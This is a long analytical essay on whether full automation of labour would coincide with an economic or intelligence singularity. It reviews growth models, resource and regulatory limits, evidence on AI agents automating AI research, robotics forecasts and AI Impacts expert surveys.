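| If machines can eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but the path looks ordinary for 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
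| If 3% of tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% | Income stays finite |

In the slow version, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. In a newer run of the fast version, in Jones's May slides, growth reaches 13 per cent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to the model, dates that growth rate to 2040.

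In the slow version with full automation, machines take most of a century or longer to do everything, and growth explodes when the last weak links disappear. This is close to Hanson's own position. The simulations are therefore good evidence that growth could stay ordinary for a long time while automation advances, but they support the claim that full automation would coincide with the singularity if the last task is eventually automated. Jones's own summary is "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" In the abstract of his paper of the same title, he wrote that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post on Jones's essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, likewise limits its forecast to the medium term.

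The middle case in the simulations is the least certain. Here people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback from output through ideas and automation back to output in a single number, Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If it is below 1, growth settles at

*g* = Φ*n* / (1 − Φ),

where *n* is the growth rate of the population. They put Φ at 0.95 in the slow version and *n* at 1 per cent a year, which gives 19 per cent, though the economy takes a very long time to get there. With Φ at 0.9, the same formula gives 9 per cent. With a constant population it gives zero, so the eventual speed-up in this case relies on the population growth that demographers expect to end this century.

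Bayesian Investor accepts the mechanism but expects at least 30 per cent growth by 2040. He thinks robots will do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030. After that, human labour would mostly stop limiting production, and the elasticity between tasks would no longer matter. If he is right about robots, his conclusion about growth largely follows, although other limits could still hold growth back. He disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about the date of full automation.

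### A hundredfold gain spread over two centuries

Even if full automation makes the world enormously richer, the multi-century view creates a problem for the coincidence claim, because a growth rate depends on how long a gain takes as well as on its size. The table spreads three gains evenly over four periods. Its rates compound continuously, so 15 per cent is equivalent to annual growth of 17 per cent, and 46 per cent to 58.5 per cent.

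| Time taken | 10-fold gain | 100-fold gain | 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 1.2% a year | 2.3% a year | 4.6% a year |
| 80 years | 2.9% | 5.8% | 12% |
| 30 years | 7.7% | 15% | 31% |
| 10 years | 23% | 46% | 92% |

A 100-fold gain spread over two centuries is 2.3 per cent a year, which would roughly double the present growth rate if added to it. The same gain would have to arrive within about seventeen and a half years to produce explosive growth on its own. People who expect full automation to come later and more gradually have less reason to expect a sudden jump in growth when it arrives.

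#### Whether the last tasks bring most of the gain

Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the gain would come unevenly. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, automating the last ones raises output far more than automating the first, because it removes the last limits on output. If machines took over 1 per cent of today's human tasks every year, growth would be slow at first and extremely fast towards the end.

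The harmonic-mean model confirms this. If machines take over the same number of tasks each year and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, annual growth is 2/τ, where τ is the number of years left until the last task is automated. Growth is 2 per cent with a century to go and 10 per cent with twenty years to go, and it becomes explosive about seven and a half years before the end. The formula does not depend on how long the whole process takes, so automation that takes three hundred years ends in the same burst of growth as automation that takes thirty.

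The burst is shorter if machines do a large but limited amount of each task. If they do 100 times as much as people did, displaced workers stay idle, and automation spreads evenly over 200 years, output rises about ninefold in the first 180 years and elevenfold in the last twenty. Growth is explosive for only about the last two years. After that, it depends on how fast machines can make more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves warn against assuming unlimited machine labour. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most.

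This reply also assumes a steady pace until the last task. If machines take over a constant share of what remains, as in Aghion and colleagues' model, the last tasks are just as valuable but take so long to automate that growth never rises. Hanson's bell curve of job difficulty falls between these two cases. At its slowest speed, automation reaches 99.9 per cent after four centuries, and the harmonic-mean model gives growth of 6.6 per cent a year at that point. That would be extraordinary for the world economy but far below 30 per cent.

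Hanson's strongest reason to expect a sudden gain is the plateau of jobs equally hard to automate, which he expects with emulations but not with ordinary software. His estimate of two to four centuries, however, is for software. A long wait is therefore plausible if automation comes through software, and a sudden finish is plausible if it comes through emulations. To expect both, one has to expect software to progress slowly and emulations to arrive late, with people still doing most of the valuable work until then.

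Rising wages could shorten the slow tail. As people's remaining tasks take a growing share of the economy's income, firms have more incentive to automate them, even with costly robots like those in Trammell and Korinek's example. But a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick solution, and many medical problems have stayed unsolved for decades despite the large rewards for solving them.

The last jobs to be automated may also matter little to everyone else. Full automation requires automating even the most difficult occupation, which might be something like restoring church organs, while the jump in growth requires automating only the tasks that the economy can't do without, however difficult they are. If the world can manage with fewer organ restorers, the jump could come long before full automation, and automating their work would barely change world output.

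#### Whether automation could take that long

Erdil and Besiroglu also doubt that the transition could be so slow. The largest plausible gap they found in earlier work was that AI able to automate everything would need about ten billion times as much training computation as the first AI with a noticeable economic effect. They think cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more spending would close that gap in thirty to forty years at the slowest.

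This argument counts against the multi-century view itself, and only if computation is what limits machines. Even full automation in thirty to forty years wouldn't guarantee explosive growth. Spread evenly over 35 years, a 100-fold gain is growth of 14 per cent a year, and reaching 30 per cent would take a 10,000-fold gain.

So most of the gain from automating essential tasks does come last, and the simple version of the spreading argument fails. But this supports the coincidence claim only if the last essential tasks are automated within about a decade of one another, and a slow history of automation gives no particular reason to expect that.

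### Work that people keep

If AI takes decades to transform the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect in *AI as Normal Technology*, even an enormous gain could arrive without explosive growth. A 100-fold gain spread over forty years would add about 12 per cent a year, several times the growth rate of recent decades but well below 30 per cent. Their framework doesn't extend past any discontinuity, so it gives better support for a gradual approach to full automation than for a prediction about what follows.

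#### Regulation

Governments could slow the process further, for example by limiting large training runs, restricting the data that developers may use, or requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals. In the weak-link model, a law that reserves a task for people has the same effect as machines being unable to do it.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. The more output AI could add, the more a country would lose by banning it, and rival governments would want its military benefits. They compare such a ban to England's attempt to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament eventually gave up. Better algorithms also make AI cheaper to train, so a ban would need ever closer surveillance to stay effective.

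The English case shows how hard it is to confine a profitable technology, but a restriction doesn't have to hold forever to prevent a jump in growth. If rules that people often evade still spread a 100-fold gain over sixty years, the gain adds less than 8 per cent a year. But a single large country that allowed full automation could grow explosively by itself, and might make up most of the world economy within a few years.

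#### Services that people want from people

Customers may insist on a human for some services even when a machine would do the job better. For example, chess programs beat every human player, yet people still pay to watch human tournaments. The survey definition of full automation excludes work in which being human is itself an advantage, so such weak links could remain after full automation. They are probably the best reason to think full automation might never bring a lasting singularity in the economists' sense.

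In Jones and Tonetti's model, if such tasks are essential and permanent, output grows quickly for a while as machines take over everything else. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do, assumed to be 0.5 per cent a year. An economy in which machines do 97 per cent of the tasks would thus end up growing more slowly than today's, with nearly all its income going to labour rather than capital.

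Erdil and Besiroglu accept that these preferences would reduce growth but argue that the gain before the slowdown would still be huge. Even if people insisted on humans for a quarter of all tasks and σ were only a third, output would rise eightfold. They consider 5 to 10 per cent of tasks and a σ of 0.7 more realistic, which gives a gain of between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold or somewhat more. Automation would have to take less than eight years to produce explosive growth on the pessimistic figures, but could take 26 years or more and still do so on the figures they prefer.

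The preferences matter only if people insist on those particular services. Someone who finds human waiters too expensive can eat at home, and few people would pay a hundred times as much for a house because humans built it instead of machines. Erdil and Besiroglu add that world output might be the wrong measure of such an economy. If prices reflected what people would pay for human company, output could rise slowly while energy use, chip production and military power grew explosively. That would be a singularity by some standards, but it would hardly appear in the output statistics economists use to define one.

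### Energy, land and materials

Natural resources could become the weak link after machines have replaced people. Their owners receive about 5 per cent of income, and this share would limit output in the same way as the last 5 per cent of tasks. If the supply of natural resources stayed fixed while everything else became free, output could rise at most 20-fold with σ at 0.5 and 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3. A 20-fold gain within ten years would still be explosive, but over two centuries it would mean growth of just 1.5 per cent a year.

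This limit is much tighter than the one set by the sunlight reaching the Earth, and it assumes that nobody opens new mines, builds solar farms or uses materials more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek doubt that resources will be this limiting soon. If resources were becoming a weak link, their owners' share of income would be growing, but it isn't rising appreciably. The rare-earth metals used in electronics are spread thinly through much of the Earth's crust, so people could keep extracting them with enough energy.

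Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how far the economy could expand before it ran out of space and energy. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If land use grew in proportion to output, output could rise about 67-fold before all habitable land was built up, including farms and forests. They put the practical limit from land and energy together at about a 100-fold gain, and conclude that this would still permit explosive growth if the transition to full automation took twenty years or less.

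In the short run, construction time may limit growth more than land or energy does. A power station takes years to build, however cheap the labour is. China has sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year, and came close to 15 per cent in some years. Explosive growth would mean adding factories and power stations roughly twice as fast as China did at its best, which Erdil and Besiroglu find plausible with AI's help. A cruder estimate of theirs puts the chance that a new bottleneck appears before growth rises tenfold at 40 per cent, based on how often bottlenecks appeared as growth accelerated in the past, but they think the true chance is much lower. After weighing nine objections, they judge that if AI that can do most or all work arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. They consider any estimate below 20 per cent unreasonable.

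### Who pays for the machines

Replacing every worker also takes a great deal of investment, and part of today's investment comes from workers' savings. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (6 October 2026), Edhan and Hellman ask when automation could be funded without those savings. They use "artificial labour" to mean AI systems and robots that do people's work. It replaces workers in production, but owners can accumulate it like capital. Automation reaches *breakaway* when the savings of those who own capital and artificial labour cover all the investment that further automation needs.

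Suppose that owners receive 40 per cent of income and save 40 per cent of it, while workers receive 60 per cent and save 10 per cent of it. Owners then save 16 per cent of output and workers save 6 per cent. A slow programme of automation that needs 15 per cent of output has already reached breakaway, because owners can pay for it alone. A fast one that needs 25 per cent cannot be funded, because the whole economy saves only 22 per cent. If the slow programme eventually raises the owners' share of income to 65 per cent, they save 26 per cent of output and can pay for the fast one alone. Automation could therefore start gradually and speed up later, with no change in what machines can do.

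Edhan and Hellman point out that automation can also reduce the savings that fund it, if it cuts wages, and so workers' savings, before owners' income has grown enough to make up the loss. A programme that moves too quickly could stall this way. In the example, though, owners save four times as much of each dollar as workers do, so total savings fall only if workers lose more than four dollars for every dollar owners gain. People who live on capital do currently save more than people who live on wages, which makes such a stall less likely.

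Automation stays past breakaway only if each further advance raises owners' savings enough to cover the extra investment it requires. Rising output helps meet this condition, and so does a shift of income from workers to owners. Edhan and Hellman show that a large enough shift can meet it even if the advance lowers total output. An economy could therefore finance its own move to full automation while growing slowly or even shrinking.

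## The case that an intelligence explosion comes first and soon

Many AI researchers expect the singularity, which here means Good's loop of machines designing better machines, to come before full automation. In the factory argument, it comes only once machines can replace workers throughout the economy. An intelligence explosion, however, requires machines to take over only one occupation, AI research, so it could begin within a few years, while people still do most other jobs. The much better AI that resulted would then help to automate those jobs. If these researchers are right, full automation is not centuries away, and it is a separate event from the singularity.

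In the expected sequence, automated coding leads to automated research and then to rapidly improving AI. That AI makes robots good enough for physical work, and firms across the economy adopt them. The sequence could stall at any step, and the later steps depend on mines and factories as well as software.

### Why automating AI research could be enough

Chan, Winter and colleagues set out the argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026). The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the neural networks behind today's AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They think AI companies may well automate their own research before most other work, because it is mostly digital, it often has clear measures of success, and no one has better data on how it is done than the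 companies themselves.

An automated workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers that frontier companies now employ. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would need about as much computing power to run as current models do.

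Software also improves faster than hardware, because a company can use a new model to help develop its successor almost immediately, while better chips may need factories that take years to build. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, with the stock of chips roughly constant.

Twenty million artificial researchers would set off an intelligence explosion only if, as in the growth models, the returns to additional research effort (λ) exceed the rate at which ideas get harder to find (β). Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of λ that are 1.2 to 1.9 times β in three areas of AI software, compared with about a third of β in the economy as a whole.

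They average these estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The growth rate of AI software quality, *A*, is then proportional to *A*^0.39, so each doubling of quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every four and a half months. Starting from that pace, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The formula implies infinitely many doublings within about 19 months, so it must fail before then.

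The estimates are shaky. For two of the three areas, the plausible range includes ratios below 1, at which progress would slow down even after full automation of research. The data also come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers, in which case the ratio would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. On the other hand, most studies ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise the estimate.

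### Automated coding and automated research

Coding is the step closest to completion. AI wrote a few per cent of approved code at Anthropic in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. A fully automated coder would have to do the whole job without a programmer's help. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expected one by 2031, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (January 2026).

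Writing most of the code is still a long way from doing the research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue. The company next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

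A follow-up in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), measured how often agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) finished real work inside the company. Their estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the gain may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate. The table combines the follow-up's figures for particular tasks with the broader categories that TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports from the same research.

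| Kind of work at OpenAI | Tasks that agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running models and serving them to users | 25% |

The last row shows why a high share of AI-written code can be misleading. An agent may write nearly every line of a program and still need a person to notice that it doesn't work.

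Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Claude may lead the easier projects, so its share of the progress could be smaller than its share of the work.

Original ideas may be the hardest part of research to automate. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who handle the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring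 credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

An experiment with nearly a thousand AI agents from 35 laboratories found a similar gap. The agents produced 936 studies in twelve weeks and founded their own journal, according to a Russian press report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). In a blind comparison with recent papers by people, the agents' studies scored higher for experimental rigour (9.0 out of 10 against 7.0) but lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45). The judges were also AI systems, which makes the scores hard to interpret. People set the general directions and budgets, and the agents tended to choose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests.

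If agents continue to lack good ideas, the automation of research could stall, leaving people to direct ever larger teams of machines. Forecasters who expect early automation think agents will soon overcome this weakness. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations of the length of tasks AI can complete, which reach months-long research projects by mid-2028. In May, Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

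In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier this year he would have put it most of a decade away or more. He thinks machines will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Progress in mathematics helped change his mind. Pachocki also compares AI research to mathematics, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. After one upgrade, an OpenAI model began answering long-standing mathematical questions in quick succession, and he thinks a similar run of fundamental advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027".

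Mathematics may be a poor guide to AI research, because a proof can be checked with little effort. A new way of training a large model may look promising in a small trial but fail at full scale, and a full-scale test can require a great many chips. The comparison is better for ideas that researchers can test on small models, and Pachocki says simple ideas of this sort have often gone unnoticed for years.

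### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Better AI speeds up research now, but that does not by itself produce an explosion. Each improvement has to cause a larger one, without help from more people or more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration and estimate how close the industry is to it. Their condition multiplies the strength of three links:

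(progress per unit of research effort) × (research effort gained from better AI) × (better AI gained from progress) > 1.

They estimate the first link at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI training have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and put the third link at about 6.5 points on that index. The second link must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

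Cunningham and colleagues then look at recent models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with the company's first coding agent in February 2025. In a survey this year, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well short of the threshold. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but appear to be strengthening.

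An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the first seven points added nothing and the fourfold gain came entirely from the last nine, each of those nine would have added about 17 per cent, above the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. If Claude has only doubled their productivity, the average is about 4 per cent a point. The gain in programmers' productivity also overstates the effect on research as a whole, because research needs chips as well as labour.

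Pachocki's account fits a loop that is working but still weak. OpenAI's models improved much faster in 2026 at predicting text, which he considers the best guide to AI progress. The company attributes the faster improvement mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. However, the blogger Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the improvement curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Zvi doubts this but considers it possible.

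If the loop passes the threshold, limited computing power could still slow it. Larger models may need larger experiments, and some of the best algorithms may help only on computers that nobody has built yet. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, however fast the researchers work. The supply of internet text is also growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. AI companies increasingly train models on problems with checkable answers instead, which works well for code but less well for biology.

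The acceleration could also end after a short spurt. Suppose that training a model has two stages that cost the same, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that stage free, the total cost only halves. This is the weak-link problem within a single industry. Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely because they expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others.

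They also warn that the acceleration might be narrow. AI could become superhuman at mathematics, software and optimising its own algorithms, while improving slowly at everything that is hard to check. That would be an intelligence explosion of a kind, but it would have little effect on the jobs of nurses or electricians. Progress might spill over into other work, for example if a narrow system discovered how to make AI learn a new task from very few examples. The claim that full automation would follow from the explosion depends on such spillover.

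### Replies from Hanson and other sceptics

Hanson debated this scenario with Yudkowsky in 2008. He doubted that one machine or small project could improve itself faster than the rest of the world was improving everything else. He argued that useful innovations are mostly small and come from many places, and that projects that fall behind can borrow from those ahead.

He has a similar doubt because he sees the mind as a collection of tools, so an AI that gets better at designing one tool still has all the others to improve. A data centre full of artificial researchers would also lack the practical experience that he considers essential to innovation. If he is right, automating AI research would speed up one industry, much as design software has helped engineers make better chips.

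Chan and colleagues accept that earlier technologies also fed back into their own development, but they think machines would do more of the work this time, with each advance speeding up a growing share of the next round of research. Another problem with Hanson's argument is that it works best against a single project that leaves everyone else behind. If several companies automated their research at about the same time and copied one another's ideas, the whole industry could accelerate together.

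The figures from OpenAI partly support him. Success rates between 25 and 79 per cent suggest a set of tools improving at different speeds more than a general ability to do research. But the agents roughly doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, which is hard to reconcile with progress taking centuries.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, disputes how fast AI agents are improving. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that tests of AI favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real research is messy. He looked at the length of task that agents inside OpenAI complete 80 per cent of the time. Between June and October, it grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from benchmarks had implied, and the gap is widening.

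This is good evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. It is less useful for judging Hanson's, because even if progress is several times slower than *AI 2027* predicted, AI systems could still automate AI research within a couple of decades. An 80 per cent success rate is a demanding standard for work that people will check. An agent that succeeds half the time can still save a researcher many hours if its failures are easy to spot.

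### From software to robots

If AI research were automated by 2030 and an intelligence explosion followed, people would still be doing physical work such as plumbing. How long they continued would depend on how quickly very capable AI could take over that work, and even people who expect rapid progress in software disagree about this by decades.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, discusses a related milestone that they call self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that could keep running and expanding its own mines, power stations, chip factories and robots after every human had died. Cotra, who works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, has a median of 50 years. He gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never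 happening.

AI could become self-sufficient before machines could do every human job, because it would not need hairdressers or childminders. But self-sufficiency would require a huge number of robots already at work, whereas full automation requires only that engineers could build them. The debate is therefore most useful as evidence about how long physical automation would take once the software was ready. Cotra recalled Lee saying that the necessary cognitive abilities might well exist within ten years, so most of the gap between their forecasts comes from their views on physical automation.

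Lee's pessimism comes from reporting on machines that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the conversation, he saw small delivery robots carrying lunches at George Mason University and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he doesn't think a major hardware breakthrough was needed. Self-driving cars handled 99 per cent of situations correctly a decade ago, and handling the rest took years.

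Humanoid robots have further to go. Lee points out that a human hand has many touch sensors and very fine control of force, and that a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Once a good prototype exists, he expects that building 100 million to a billion cheap, durable robots will take another 10 to 20 years.

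Cotra thinks software limits today's robots more than their bodies do. If so, better AI would make existing designs useful, and production could grow quickly from its current base. She expects general-purpose robots to learn many physical tasks together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing from one broad body of training data. She also thinks very intelligent systems might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines based on biology.

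The timing depends heavily on how fast robots are manufactured. The table shows when the total number of robots made since the start of 2025 would reach Lee's two figures if Epoch AI's production trends continued. The middle row instead uses a one-year doubling time, close to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for self-replicating robots.

| Production in 2025 | Doubling time | 100 million made | 1 billion made |
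|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 humanoid robots | 6 months | 2032 | 2033 |
| 16,000 humanoid robots | 1 year | 2037 | 2040 |
| 570,000 robotic arms | 8 years | 2057 | 2083 |

The first two rows are close to Cotra's forecast, and the last is close to Lee's. But the first trend starts from a tiny base, and it will continue only if customers find the robots useful. The table also does not include wear. If each robot lasted only a week, the world would not have 100 million working robots until about 2043, even with production doubling every year. Robots that wore out so quickly could not build their own replacements in time, so people would have to keep the factories running.

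Lee expects firms to pair specialised machines with people for a long time. A robot bolted to a factory floor may do 99 per cent of a task while someone brings it parts and repairs it. The remaining 1 per cent is scattered around the world, in places such as mines, crawl spaces and telephone poles. He expects AI to be able to direct everything by instructing people through earpieces at least a decade before robots can do all the work. At that stage, he thinks, it would take tens of millions of people to sustain an AI civilisation.

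He is also unsure that AI could learn what experienced workers know. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because making more chips is so valuable, and that more intelligent systems will need fewer attempts to work out the rest.

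Both would be persuaded by the number, cost and reliability of humanoid robots over the next few years. Neither forecast supports a wait of several centuries, except that Lee gives some chance to full automation never happening. But on Lee's median forecast, an explosion around 2030 would come decades before machines could run even the part of the economy that AI depends on. Chan and colleagues allow for such a delay, noting that superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all still took time.

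### Chace's avalanche and Kurzweil's dates

Calum Chace also separates the arrival of superintelligence from the end of paid work, but he expects paid work to end suddenly. He argues in Forbes that as long as machines cannot do some jobs, automation makes the economy richer and creates demand for people in those jobs. Workers have to change jobs more and more often, but nearly everyone still has one. When machines can do the last of these jobs too, employment collapses. He cites horses as a precedent. The United States had 22 million working horses in 1915 and has about two million horses today.

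If Chace is right, low unemployment would not mean that either singularity was far away. An intelligence explosion could be well under way while almost everyone still had a job. But his avalanche depends on displaced workers being able to do the jobs that remain. If the last jobs were in electrical work and nursing, many former translators and accountants would lack the skills for them, and unemployment would rise long before full automation.

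Kurzweil puts the two milestones further apart. He has long predicted that machines will match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity will follow in 2045, once people have merged with far more powerful machines. He expects exponential improvement to continue between those dates, which leaves time for full automation before the singularity, whereas an intelligence explosion that began in 2029 would be over long before 2045. He still thinks AI is roughly on schedule.

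Kurzweil's economic forecast has done worse. In 2001 he wrote that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year, and that the rate would keep rising. The Foundation for American Innovation found that from 2002 to 2024 growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, after the pandemic. He argues that national accounts miss most of the value of digital goods because many of them are free. A smartphone far outperforms the computer that MIT bought for $3.1 million in 1963, but adds only a few hundred dollars to measured output.

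He may be right about the value, but the explanation is awkward for anyone who defines the singularity as a jump in economic growth. If most of the benefits of AI also came as free services, life could change profoundly while measured growth stayed ordinary. The foundation expects American living standards, measured by output per person, to rise only modestly up to about 2035. Elon Musk, by contrast, has forecast double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months. In the foundation's statistical model of recent American growth, a single quarter at an annual rate of 10 per cent would be well outside the normal range.

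## What expert surveys say about the date

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked thousands of AI researchers for dates in four surveys since 2016. In the latest one, researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2042. Researchers who were asked about occupations instead of tasks gave a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2098. The second date is less than a century away, but it is 56 years later than the first, even though the two milestones sound almost identical. Anyone who cites these surveys for or against the multi-century view has to decide which answer to believe.

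### Four surveys since 2016

The table gives the year by which each survey's combined forecast reached 50 per cent. The last column gives the number of years from the survey to that date.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation | Gap | Wait for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 122 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 93 years |
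| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 74 years |

The latest figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey. AI Impacts did not publish the survey itself until September 2026. The 2016 date for full automation comes from a small prediction market's page, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*. Traders in that market gave a 69 per cent chance that the next survey would put full automation after 2080, and it did.

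Hanson gave even odds that machines would match most people at intellectual work by roughly 2150. That date would not have stood out in the first two surveys, although full automation is a more demanding milestone. The researchers' date for full automation is now about half a century earlier than Hanson's date for the easier milestone.

Researchers changed their minds most between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 became widely known. The expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues also asked in both years about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or beating novices at Atari games after twenty minutes of play. The expected dates for those tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The large shifts therefore probably reflect a change in respondents' general impression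 of AI more than a recalculation of what remains to be done.

The samples are large by the standards of the field. In 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, about 15 per cent of those AI Impacts contacted. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading journals and conferences. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

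Low response rates matter only if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, explains in the organisation's *FAQ* on its methods that invitations kept the topic vague and respondents were paid so that people without strong opinions about AI would also take part. The measurable biases suggest that the published dates are slightly late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply in 2023, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably had too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their work. The survey also took place two months before Anthropic released its first coding agent.

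### How three answers become one date

The year 2116 is an aggregate that no respondent gave directly. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being reached. The other half gave a probability for each of three fixed dates. AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

The question format makes a large difference. In 2023, people given fixed dates put HLMI 34 years away, while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

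Half of the sample was asked how likely full automation was within 10, 20 and 50 years, so they gave no estimates for years after 2073. Their typical answer for 2073 was a 10 per cent chance. A forecast of 2116 therefore relies on a fitted curve to extend their answers by more than four decades.

The method of averaging also matters, as Adamczewski (2024) showed in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 answers. The first two rows of the table follow the original method, and the third follows his own. (His reconstruction of the original method puts full automation at 2110 instead of 2116.)

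| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 is largely a product of averaging, so it supports the multi-century view less strongly than it seems to. Suppose that seven forecasters out of ten are sure of full automation by 2080 and the other three are sure that it will take a thousand years. The average probability reaches 70 per cent in 2080 and can't rise to 80 per cent until the other three forecasters' date arrives. The median probability, which Adamczewski uses, reaches 100 per cent in 2080 regardless of the other three forecasts.

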